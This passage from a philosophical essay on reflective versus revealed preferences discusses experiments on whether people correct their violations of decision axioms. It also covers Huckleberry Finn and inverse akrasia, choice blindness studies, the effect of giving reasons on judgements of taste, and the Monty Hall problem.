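| Transitivity | If you take x over y and y over z, take x over z | 83% | 11% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you take x from x, y and z, take x from x and y | 83% | 12% |
| Independence | If you take x over y, do the same when each is mixed with z in the same proportion | 83% | 14% |
| Branch independence | If x and y are each mixed with the same z, replacing z in both should not change your choice | 82% | 15% |

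Ben broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives by choosing a cigarette from three options but gum when the cigarette and gum were the only two. People break another rule, branch independence, in Allais's lotteries, where C and D replace the 89% chance of $1 million in A and B with an 89% chance of nothing. A closely related rule is called independence.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Accepting a rule did not make participants more likely to follow it. They broke accepted rules 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

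In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their lottery choices, with a short explanation. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing. Their earnings depended on one decision picked at random from the original and revised ones.

There were 468 such conflicts involving the six standard rules. In 47% of them, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule and kept their choices. They left 37% as they were. In the remaining 3%, they made revisions that did neither cleanly.

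| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Gave up the rule | Left inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six opposites together | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

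Among people who resolved a conflict between a standard rule and their own lottery choices by keeping one and giving up the other, nearly four in five kept the rule. Only 36% did so when the rule was the opposite of a standard one. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards, but they don't claim this about violations in general.

If the conclusion is right, these participants didn't need new tastes to change their choices, much like Ron, who stopped asking for the wrong medicine after a short conversation with a doctor. But the 47% is an average, and the figure varied widely between rules. The dominance rule alone accounted for about two-fifths of the conflicts.

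### Which violations do people correct?

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time, correcting for some participants contributing many more conflicts than others. People still wanted each standard rule far more often than its opposite. But they changed their lottery choices to fit the standard rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Under the original statistical test, the difference was also significant for branch independence.

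For some of the other rules, there was too little data to find a difference between the rule and its opposite. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but this supports treating those violations as mistakes less strongly than it seems to, because only 5% of participants had wanted the opposite rule, and they produced just seven conflicts for comparison. For the opposite of branch independence, there were eight.

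The result for independence is harder to dismiss. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment on that rule alone, with 500 people. Three-quarters of them wanted the rule and a quarter wanted its opposite. They changed their lottery choices in 31% of the 471 cases where those choices conflicted with independence, and in 31% of the 216 cases where they conflicted with its opposite. With this many conflicts, a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference. The result is a problem for Savage because independence is so close to the principle he thought he had broken by mistake.

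Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, clearly more than the 7% for people who had accepted and broken its opposite, but far below the 78% correction rate in the Ohio laboratory. In the new experiment, 78% of participants wanted the rule and 51% wanted its opposite, so at least 29% wanted both, although the two rules prescribe contrary choices. Many of these people either did not understand the diagrams or did not much care what they agreed to.

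Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations when a rule is simple enough for them to see what they did wrong. The three rules with the fewest corrections in Ohio were dominance, independence and branch independence, which all involve mixtures of lotteries. For independence, they also suggest an alternative explanation, that people understand the rule and reject it. People who can't see the violation may still be acting against a preference that better reasoning would bring out, but those who see it and don't mind probably aren't.

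Dominance gives some reason to think that difficulty is a large part of the story. One of the choices in Ohio was between these two lotteries:

- a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19
- a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19

Someone comparing the lotteries line by line is likely to notice only that $16 is much more than $3 and choose the first. But the second lottery is at least as likely as the first to pay more than any given amount. It is hard to think of a good reason to want the first lottery after seeing this, and nine in ten participants had accepted the rule against choosing it. Even so, they left about half of their dominance violations unchanged. Leaving a choice unchanged is evidently not a reliable sign that someone has thought it over and approved of it.

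People correct more of their choices when the rules are easier to grasp. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They broke independence into six simpler rules, used only chances of 25% and 50%, and gave everyone some training in probability. One of the simpler rules is that whether a lottery plays out in one step or two should not matter if the final chances are the same. A student might break this rule by taking the safer investment when the chances appeared in two steps and the riskier one when they appeared in one. The researchers then showed both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently. The student could then change either choice, or both.

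Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure. Their inconsistencies between different presentations of a choice fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second visit. Transitivity violations, in which a student preferred investment A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%.

The students did not become noticeably more cautious or more daring on average, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a change. The random variation in their answers fell by an estimated 70%. This looks more like people removing errors from their choices than adopting a new attitude to risk.

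The exception was a rule that Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, which roughly requires people to ignore outcomes that might have happened but did not. The students broke it just as often after several rounds of reconsideration. Allais defends taking A and D on similar grounds, since the 1% chance of nothing seems worse to someone who could have had a million for certain. People may be less willing to give up an inconsistency when they have a reason for it.

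### When people have a reason to break the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw the rule, which is something of an argument for following it, but no argument for breaking it. The economists Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 participants and real money. Everyone first made a pair of Allais-type choices. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's case for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Then everyone chose again.

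At first, 60 of the 147 people broke the principle, but 32 of them followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it at first, 31 switched to the choices Allais defended, and two broke it in the reverse way, for which nobody seems to have an argument. So 41% broke the principle both before and after the arguments.

The total number of violations did not change, but the kind of violation did. Before reading the arguments, participants broke the principle about as often in the reverse direction as in the direction Allais described. Afterwards, 50 of them made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. Savage's argument seems to have worked well on people who had no good reason for their choices. Allais's argument gave a reason to people who had not been using one, and many of them acted on it.

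This is a problem for the view that a choice made after hearing an argument shows a person's real preference. The 31 people who moved towards Allais and the 32 who moved towards Savage had all, if anything, thought longer than before. Nobody knows what either group would have chosen if they had heard both sides at length and come back a week later.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave people a reason to break the rules without stating any argument. They recruited 349 people in Bonn, and for 237 of them they chose lotteries and a layout that made it easy to see how one might regret a choice. In one of the problems, a random number determined which column would be paid out:

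| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2, so Lottery 1 dominates. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose Lottery 2 and stand by it. In an earlier study by other researchers, which used the same problem with prizes a third of the size, 42% of 90 people chose Lottery 2.

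The Bonn researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Among participants whose behaviour the researchers could classify clearly, 24% never broke a rule, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% did so intentionally. However, more than half of the 237 participants did not fit any of these groups, so intentional violators made up about 23% of all participants and those who only made mistakes about 11%.

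These figures include people who never accepted the rule. Someone who breaks transitivity and consistently rejects it isn't acting against a rule she accepts, so her behaviour is evidence about the appeal of transitivity, not about whether people live up to their own standards. Herweg and colleagues still have a good reason to count her. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people like her no chance to revise anything, and leaving them out could make the rules look more widely acceptable than they are.

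The remaining 112 participants in Bonn are more comparable to those in Ohio, because both groups saw the lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances. Herweg and colleagues looked only at those who had accepted a rule and then broken it. In 95 such conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule 11% of the time, gave up the rule 36% of the time, and left the conflict alone 52% of the time. For transitivity, none of the 42 conflicts led to a successful correction, compared with 66% in Ohio.

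The two experiments differed in too many ways to say what caused such a large gap. In Bonn the lotteries were different, the list included no opposites, and the rules were called "choice assistants". Participants there also reviewed all their choices relating to a rule at once, while those in Ohio dealt with one violation at a time. A person who sees that she has broken a rule twice may start to wonder whether she believes in it.

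The layout of the lotteries alone affected how often people broke dominance. About half of them did so at least once when a table showed which prizes lined up with which, but no one did when the same lotteries appeared as plain lists. The table may have reminded people of the regret they might feel, or it may have made the better lottery harder to spot. The later revisions suggest some of each, since mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

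### Pleasing the experimenter, or misunderstanding the question

A participant who is asked to reconsider her answer may well suspect it was wrong. If she changes it to be agreeable, or to avoid looking foolish, the new choice is not evidence of what she prefers. Real payments make this less likely, but she may not care much about the few dollars at stake.

To check whether students were changing their answers just because someone had asked about them, Benjamin and colleagues also asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students revised only 1.9% of those pairs, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so being asked was not enough to explain the changes. The test doesn't rule out that students wanted to please the researchers, because a student who noticed two different answers on the screen could guess that the researchers would like them to match.

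Nielsen and Rehbeck instead relied on including silly rules that reversed the sensible ones. A person who accepts whatever an authority presents should accept both kinds, but few people accepted the silly rules. Including them may, however, have made the sensible rules more appealing. In the 2026 version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out that transitivity looks especially sensible next to a rule that reverses it. Without any reversed rules on the list, only 61% of their participants on average wanted each rule, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. They also object that Nielsen and Rehbeck told people their choices were inconsistent with the rule, which suggests that the lottery choices, rather than the rule, need fixing.

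In the online experiment on independence, people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their lottery choices to fit the rule 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. People with above-average scores did each about equally often. If breaking the rule was a mistake, we would expect careful reasoners to be the most willing to correct it. Perhaps lower scorers were more inclined to defer to the rule on the screen, or perhaps they found the lotteries hard and were glad of help. One participant said afterwards that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had therefore switched them all.

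Humphrey and Kruse's participants might also have been deferring to whichever argument they read. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%, and Humphrey and Kruse take the difference to show that people were not merely deferring. The difference does show that the content of the arguments mattered to some readers, but a third of each group might still have gone along with almost any argument that an economist endorsed.

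Misunderstanding can distort the results in either direction. Someone may accept a rule because she has misread the diagram, and then change a sensible choice to fit it. Or someone may care about a rule but fail to see that she has broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they can't reliably separate people who reject a rule from people who don't understand it.

Independent evidence suggests that people often take in Allais's lotteries only superficially. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais Paradox* describes an experiment in which the usual pattern disappeared when the lotteries listed their outcomes in smaller pieces, so that an 89% chance of a prize might appear as two separate chances of the same prize. Splitting an outcome does not change what anyone stands to win, so a preference for A and D that depends on how finely the list is divided is unlikely to be a settled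 attitude to certainty. That would also fit the first round of Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, where participants saw the lotteries as strips of numbered tickets and showed no clear leaning towards Allais's choices. After reading Allais's argument, though, many people made those choices for a reason they could state, and the splitting experiment does not count against choices made for that reason.

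### Keeping an inconsistency knowingly

In the third stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants who were shown a rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it often left both unchanged. A sensible person could do this for several reasons, so it doesn't necessarily mean that these participants had no coherent preference to reveal.

Some participants probably left conflicts alone because they were tired towards the end of an hour in the laboratory, not because they endorsed the inconsistency. Each person faced six conflicts on average, and a few faced more than twenty. They left 31% alone the first time they faced a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that might be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of accepting a rule, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. There,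 the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

Participants also faced no penalty for leaving a conflict unresolved. Only one decision would count for payment, so no one would have to act on both a rule and the lottery choices that broke it. A participant who kept a rule was also letting the experimenters apply it to other lotteries she hadn't seen. She could reasonably trust the rule for those lotteries and still want an exception for the ones she had seen, especially if she barely preferred one to the other.

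Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants to accept only rules they would always want to follow, so strictly speaking, making an exception means giving up the rule. People don't usually treat their principles so strictly. A woman who believes one should never lend money to relatives may lend some to her sister, admit that she is breaking her rule, and go on believing in it. The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that such conflicts are natural. A person may sometimes side with the rule and sometimes with the particular case, without abandoning either for good.

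If someone understands that her choice of lottery conflicts with a rule she accepts, and still won't give up either, it is hard to say which one is her reflective preference. Savage could call his first choice an error because he no longer wanted it once he saw the clash, but she still wants the lottery she chose. A financial adviser who applied the rule for her could point out that she had accepted it twice, and she could reply that she had also turned down the other lottery twice.

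## Can behaviour be a better guide to what someone values than their reflection?

People can reflect badly. If someone reasons from a false principle, or doesn't know why she likes what she likes, her actions may fit what she cares about better than her considered judgement does. Savage, by contrast, trusted his second thoughts and treated his first choice as the error.

### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers usually discuss this possibility through an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near free territory, Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will have the children stolen if their owner refuses to sell. Huck is appalled. He decides he has wronged Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and he feels much better once he resolves to turn Jim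 in. He sets off in a canoe to do it and meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong because he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

On the usual definition this is weakness of will, since Huck acts against what he judges best. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Jonathan Bennett (1974) describes Huck's conflict as one between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow feeling. He points out that all the reasons are on the side of conscience. Huck thinks about what Miss Watson has done to deserve losing Jim, and about the man who owns Jim's children. When Jim says Huck is his only friend, Huck feels sick, but he doesn't weigh the claims of friendship against those of property.

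Bennett thinks Huck's real mistake came later, when he gave up on morality and decided to do whatever "come handiest at the time". Huck could have kept some principles but revised them in light of his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this in the First World War. He rejected the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country because of what he saw, including a man choking on gas.

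But Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may have to hand the child over anyway. People also don't always follow sympathy when it conflicts with their principles. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that their glory lay in carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows", and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to an inner division. Himmler acted on his principles, and it would have been far better if he had been too weak to do so.

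In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly makes the stronger claim that Huck acts for a good reason without knowing that it is a reason. She calls his action "inverse akrasia", meaning that he does the right thing against his own best judgement. If he had merely been too squeamish to see a man in chains, he would have done right by luck. But Arpaly thinks weeks on the raft have shown Huck that Jim is a person like himself, who talks the same way and has the same superstitions. Huck never thinks this through, but he finds himself apologising to Jim, which boys in his society did not do to slaves. When the slave hunters question him, he is reluctant to give Jim up largely because he has come to see him as a person, which is a good reason to protect him.

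Arpaly compares him with a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* in people's faces and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. Most people would say the student cares about his classmates and is wrong about his own values.

Huck did the right thing, which can distract us from whether his action fitted his own values. An action can be right by our standards without fitting the agent's values. Another of Arpaly's examples, which *acting rationally* (2019) summarises, avoids this problem. Emily has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and unhappy on the course and leaves, without ever concluding that she should. Suppose her unhappiness is a response to facts that matter given her own values, for instance that the research makes no use of her talents. Then she may act more rationally by leaving than she would have by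 staying. Arpaly doesn't recommend that people ignore their best judgement, and that advice would be hard to follow, because a good but unnoticed reason to leave a course can feel just like laziness.

Whether Huck values Jim's freedom depends partly on what valuing is. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, holds that a person values something only if she has a lasting favourable attitude towards it and is disposed to see that attitude as representing who she is and wants to be. Huck regards his reluctance as a defect, so on this definition he seems not to value Jim's freedom. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes, and then criticises, a rival family of views on which conduct can reveal a person's true values whether or not he endorses them or even knows about them. Both sides can agree that Huck's concern for Jim is real and that he disowns it.

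### Reading Huck's values off his conduct

If conduct is the better guide, it matters which conduct we look at. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that Bennett and Arpaly concentrate on one scene. Near the end of the novel, slave hunters have caught Jim, and Tom Sawyer persuades Huck to spread a simple rescue over three weeks so that it resembles an adventure story. The boys hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats, spiders and snakes. Huck raises practical objections to some of Tom's plans but shows no concern about Jim's suffering. Even on the raft, he expresses sympathy for the man who owns Jim's children but none for the children.

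Clarke also offers a less flattering explanation of why Huck lied to the slave hunters. Perhaps Huck sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better than slaves usually got, and shouldn't end up on a plantation far from his family. That would explain the lie as well as Arpaly's reading does, and would better explain why Huck never doubts that slavery is acceptable. He eventually decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him make an exception for Jim without changing his opinion of anyone else.

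In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly proposes a test to tell apart two people who both normally act well. If a clever book convinced them that morality requires something they have rightly refused to do, the one who cares about doing whatever is right would start doing it, while the one who cares directly about other people's welfare would go on refusing. Huck in effect faced this test, and he refused to do what he thought was right. So something other than the wish to do right moved him, but the test doesn't show whether it was respect for Jim as a person or the weaker attitude that Clarke describes. Settling that requires looking at how Huck treats other slaves, and Clarke finds that he shows no particular concern for any of the dozen or so he meets afterwards.

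### Do people know why they choose?

Huck is right about what he did, even if he misunderstands his motive. Psychologists have found that people can be badly wrong about their motives in much more ordinary settings. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which something had demonstrably influenced people's behaviour, but they gave other explanations for it.

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best. 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of them chose each pair, from left to right. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look at the interviewer.

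An earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a placebo pill before a series of electric shocks. The researchers said the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, which electric shocks also cause. People who could blame the pill for these symptoms tolerated shocks four times as strong as those who could not. When asked how they had tolerated such strong shocks, only three of twelve mentioned the pill. One said he had played with radios as a child and was used to electricity.

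Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part. These outsiders predicted much the same reasons that participants had given, including the wrong ones. Participants therefore seem to have relied on common ideas about what usually influences people rather than on memories of how they decided.

The shoppers in the stocking study may have been less ignorant of their own thinking than Nisbett and Wilson supposed. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position probably did not influence the shoppers directly. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She will tend to finish on the right, and she can truthfully deny that she chose a pair *because* it was on the right, though she would still be wrong about the stockings' quality.

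Even taken at face value, these results give reason to distrust people's accounts of their reasons, but they don't show that behaviour is a better guide to values than reflection. When a shopper picks the right-hand pair because of its position, her explanation is wrong, but her choice also tells us almost nothing about what she values.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to check people's explanations against choices they had just made. According to the textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence*, they showed each of 120 students fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the student had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that the students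 missed 308 of 354 swaps, or 87%. When the researchers described such an experiment to the students, most were confident that they would have noticed.

The researchers called this choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some students justified their supposed choice by features that only the swapped face had, while others mentioned features of the face they had originally picked. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that explanations for swapped photographs did not differ significantly from genuine explanations in certainty, detail or emotion.

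In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) used the trick in a Swedish supermarket. They asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to say which of each they preferred. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could switch the contents by turning it over unnoticed. The experimenter then asked shoppers to sample the jam and tea they had chosen again and explain each choice, but for one of the two products gave them the one they had rejected.

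Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps. They detected about a third in total, including swaps they only later said they had noticed and those where they remarked that the taste or smell had somehow changed. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half of the swaps. The researchers had promised half of the shoppers that they could take their choice home, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference for jam, and with tea these shoppers noticed only 20% of swaps, compared with 46% for the others.

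Computerised versions have reproduced the basic result. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of face swaps as they happened. Their preferences also shifted towards the faces they were led to believe they had chosen, but the shift lasted for minutes and had disappeared when researchers checked days or weeks later.

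But a person who says nothing may still have noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and by asking them afterwards to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and a computer swapped eight of their choices. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the rest. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they said anything. Ten people never reported a swap. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing whatever picture appeared.

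The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original study, with 23 people. Participants reported 60% of the swaps, but this time they could later identify only 20 of the 68 they had let pass. Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps. The rate differed greatly between the experiments, though, and on the memory test, real failures to notice swapped faces still look common. Pupils widened for unreported faces too, which suggests that people noticed more swaps than the memory test picked up, or perhaps responded to some without noticing them. The experiments also swapped pictures much more often than the original did, and a computer error is easier to suspect than a card trick. So the 87% figure probably overstates how often people miss a swap, but the 65.5% estimate can't simply be applied to the 2005 study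 to correct it.

People are harder to fool about things they know well or care about. *Restoring sight* cites a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of swaps. The pattern is less clear for politics. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that American voters in one experiment corrected only 12% of the answers that researchers had secretly altered on their paper questionnaires. In a second experiment, with a procedure less like a magic trick, participants corrected 41%. The researchers suggest that a person who sees the altered form may reason that she filled it in, so these must be her views.

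Choice blindness is as much a problem for inferring what people value from their behaviour as for inferring it from their reflection. A shopper who picks cinnamon-apple jam and then contentedly defends grapefruit as her choice has behaved in two ways that suggest opposite preferences. She may have had a preference and lost track of it, or she may never have much minded which jam she got.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

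Timothy Wilson went on to test whether thinking about reasons makes people's judgements worse. In 1991 he and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, which a consumer magazine's expert tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The other half just tasted and rated the jams.

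Wilson and Schooler correlated each student's ratings with the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.55 for students who just tasted the jams and 0.11 for those who also gave reasons. They suggested that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to match what they have written.

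Students can disagree with experts and still know what they like, so a student who loves the jam that experts ranked 44th makes no mistake by rating it highly. The experiment does show that writing down reasons changed students' ratings, because they were randomly assigned to do it. To show that it moved the ratings away from the students' own preferences, the researchers needed a standard that came from the students.

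In 1993, Wilson and several colleagues let 43 female students choose a poster to take home from two reproductions of paintings and three humorous posters. Half the students first wrote about why they liked or disliked each one. Of these students, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters on average. Presumably it is easier to explain what is good about a humorous poster than about a Monet, but the humour wears off.

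Both samples were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found a similar effect with a different task. Giving reasons made participants worse at predicting how much people would like advertisements, but better at estimating matters of fact. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people and found that those who were distracted before choosing between complicated options did no better than those who thought the choice over, contrary to what some psychologists had argued. Their analysis of earlier studies suggested that the positive results came from small, unreliable samples. The evidence suggests that listing reasons for a few minutes can spoil a judgement of taste, but there is little good evidence that people should avoid deliberating about important choices.

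### Was the reflection just not good enough?

A defender of reflective preference can accept all of this and reply that these people reflected badly. The shopper was mistaken about which jam she was tasting when she explained her choice. The students wrote about their posters for a few minutes and left out whatever they couldn't easily describe. If they had lived with each poster for a week and then thought about it, they might well have picked the paintings, as the students who gave no reasons did. Emily's reflection left out her unhappiness, which was evidence about whether the course suited her. *Acting rationally* similarly concludes that someone who feels dissatisfied while deliberating should ask whether the feeling comes from a good reason she has overlooked.

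Huck's reflection was poor too. Clarke argues that he had everything he needed to question slavery. He knew that abolitionists existed and that slavery was illegal just across the river from his home. He already disapproved of sales that split up families, and Jim kept behaving in ways that Huck had learned not to expect from a slave. Yet he never asked why abolitionists thought as they did, and after meeting the slave hunters he gave up moral deliberation altogether. Clarke thinks Huck had almost no chance of finding his mistake without more thought, but doesn't claim that more thought would have changed his mind. On this view, Huck's lie to the slave hunters matched the conclusion he would have reached if he had thought better.

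This is plausible in any single case, but it becomes a problem if the defender will make the same reply whatever happens. Suppose Huck visits the abolitionists, listens carefully, thinks for a month and still concludes that he should have turned Jim in. The defender can say that he should have thought for longer, or that someone who still accepts slavery can't have understood the arguments. If we would never count reflection as good when it sided against what Huck did, then we learn nothing about Huck by saying that better reflection would agree with his behaviour. We are expressing our own approval of it. A minister from Huck's town could argue in the same way that, with better reflection, Huck would have got over his squeamishness and handed Jim in.

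In her later paper, Arpaly criticises a similar argument, that Nazis and supporters of slavery were not competent to form moral beliefs. She says this assumes its conclusion unless there is evidence of incompetence other than the falsity of the beliefs. It is hard to see what that evidence would be, since millions of people in the American South did not all develop a mental disorder at once. Raibley has a related worry about theories that appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed and fully rational, because it is unclear what either condition means or whether meeting it would improve anyone's preferences.

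### Judging reflection without looking at its verdict

To avoid this problem, somebody has to be able to apply a standard of good reflection without knowing which conclusion the person reached. Whoever proposes the standard should also fix it in advance. The experiments suggest some conditions that qualify.

One check on a person's reflection is whether she has the relevant facts right. The explanations in the choice-blindness studies fail it, because the experimenters had lied to people about what they chose. A second is whether she reaches the same conclusion on a different day, or when the considerations come in a different order. The preferences that shifted in Singapore would fail this, since the shift faded within days or weeks. A third is whether the reasons she gives affect her preference. If she says she likes a jam because it is chunky, she should like it less when it is smooth.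 The shoppers who praised their stockings would fail, because they preferred one pair to others of exactly the same quality. For matters of taste, a further check is whether the conclusion predicts how satisfied she will be later. In the poster experiment, people who gave reasons were on average less satisfied later than people who gave none.

Conditions like these make the defender's reply a testable prediction. Researchers could let one group of students live with all five posters for a week before reflecting, then ask them again a few days later whether they would choose the paintings. If they kept choosing humorous posters, and were still pleased with them a month afterwards, then better reflection would not have led to the same choice as that of the students who chose without reflecting.

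For Huck, one might require that he hear the case for abolition from people who believe in it, talk to other enslaved people about their lives, and reach the same view again some weeks later. He would probably change his mind, but a really independent standard has to allow that he might not. The defender would then have to accept that Huck's reflective preference was to turn Jim in and that he acted against it, even though protecting Jim was the right thing to do. This result is uncomfortable but consistent. Himmler may have held his principles quite stably, and a person can endorse something terrible after thinking about it for years. A definition of reflective preference that ruled this out would be a theory of what people ought to want.

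These conditions will sometimes conflict. For instance, someone might reach a conclusion that is stable but poorly predicts what will satisfy her. Choosing between the conditions requires a separate argument.

People who trust behaviour need the same discipline. They need a reason, besides preferring the kinder Huck, to count his lie to the slave hunters as showing what he really values and to treat the three weeks of rats and snakes as a lapse under Tom's influence. Without one, his conduct can't correct his reflection, because they will have picked the conduct to fit the answer they wanted.

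## Can an agent prefer something it lacks the skill or knowledge to work out?

A fair standard of good reflection can still require more than a person can manage. The Monty Hall game is an example. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the other two. The player picks a door. The presenter, who knows where the car is, must then open one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offer her the chance to switch to the other closed door. Most people keep their first door, usually because the two closed doors seem equally likely to hide the car.

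In fact, switching wins twice as often. Suppose the player picks door 1:

| Car is behind | Presenter opens | If she keeps door 1 | If she switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door 1 | door 2 or door 3 | car | goat |
| Door 2 | door 3 | goat | car |
| Door 3 | door 2 | goat | car |

Each row has a one-in-three chance, so she wins one time in three by keeping her door and two times in three by switching.

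This depends on the presenter's rule. If he opened one of the other doors at random and revealed a goat, keeping and switching would be equally good. Opening a door at random would reveal the car in half of the games that switching would otherwise win, and the remaining half are as common as the games that keeping wins. So a player who doesn't trust the presenter may have a sensible reason to stay. But suppose another player, Maya, knows the rule, believes it, wants the car, and keeps her door because she can't follow the proof. Unlike Ron, who needed a fact about medicine B, Maya has all the facts she needs and lacks only the skill to draw the conclusion.

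Maya would plausibly endorse switching if she could think it through. She wants a car more than a goat, and she would rather have a larger chance of the car than a smaller one. Given the presenter's rule, these two preferences are enough to favour switching, so she would need no new ones to accept the result. The proof gives her a reason to switch only because she already wants the car. A player who wanted a goat could study the same table and rightly keep her door.

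One can check this without teaching her any probability. Suppose someone plays the game 300 times with each strategy and shows her that keeping the first door won about 100 cars and switching won about 200. If she then asks to switch, she has picked the strategy that serves a goal she had all along, though she still doesn't know why it works. Something like this happened to Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century. His friend Andrew Vázsonyi recalled that Erdős refused to believe the answer until he saw a computer simulation, and even then complained that he couldn't see the reason.

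Maya might have another goal that favours staying. Losing the car after switching away from it may feel much worse than losing it by staying. If the car has a value of 1, a goat behind her first door 0, and a goat she gets by switching −r, where r measures the extra regret, then switching is worth (2 − r)/3 on average and staying is worth 1/3. Staying is therefore better only if r is more than 1, which means the regret must outweigh the whole difference between a car and a goat. Some people may feel that much regret, but most players who keep their door don't give this as their reason, and Maya doesn't either.

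In one sense she still prefers to keep her door, since that is what she would say and do. But she also prefers whichever option is more likely to win the car, and that option is switching. She can have this second preference without knowing which option satisfies it, just as a driver can want the quickest way home without knowing which road it is.
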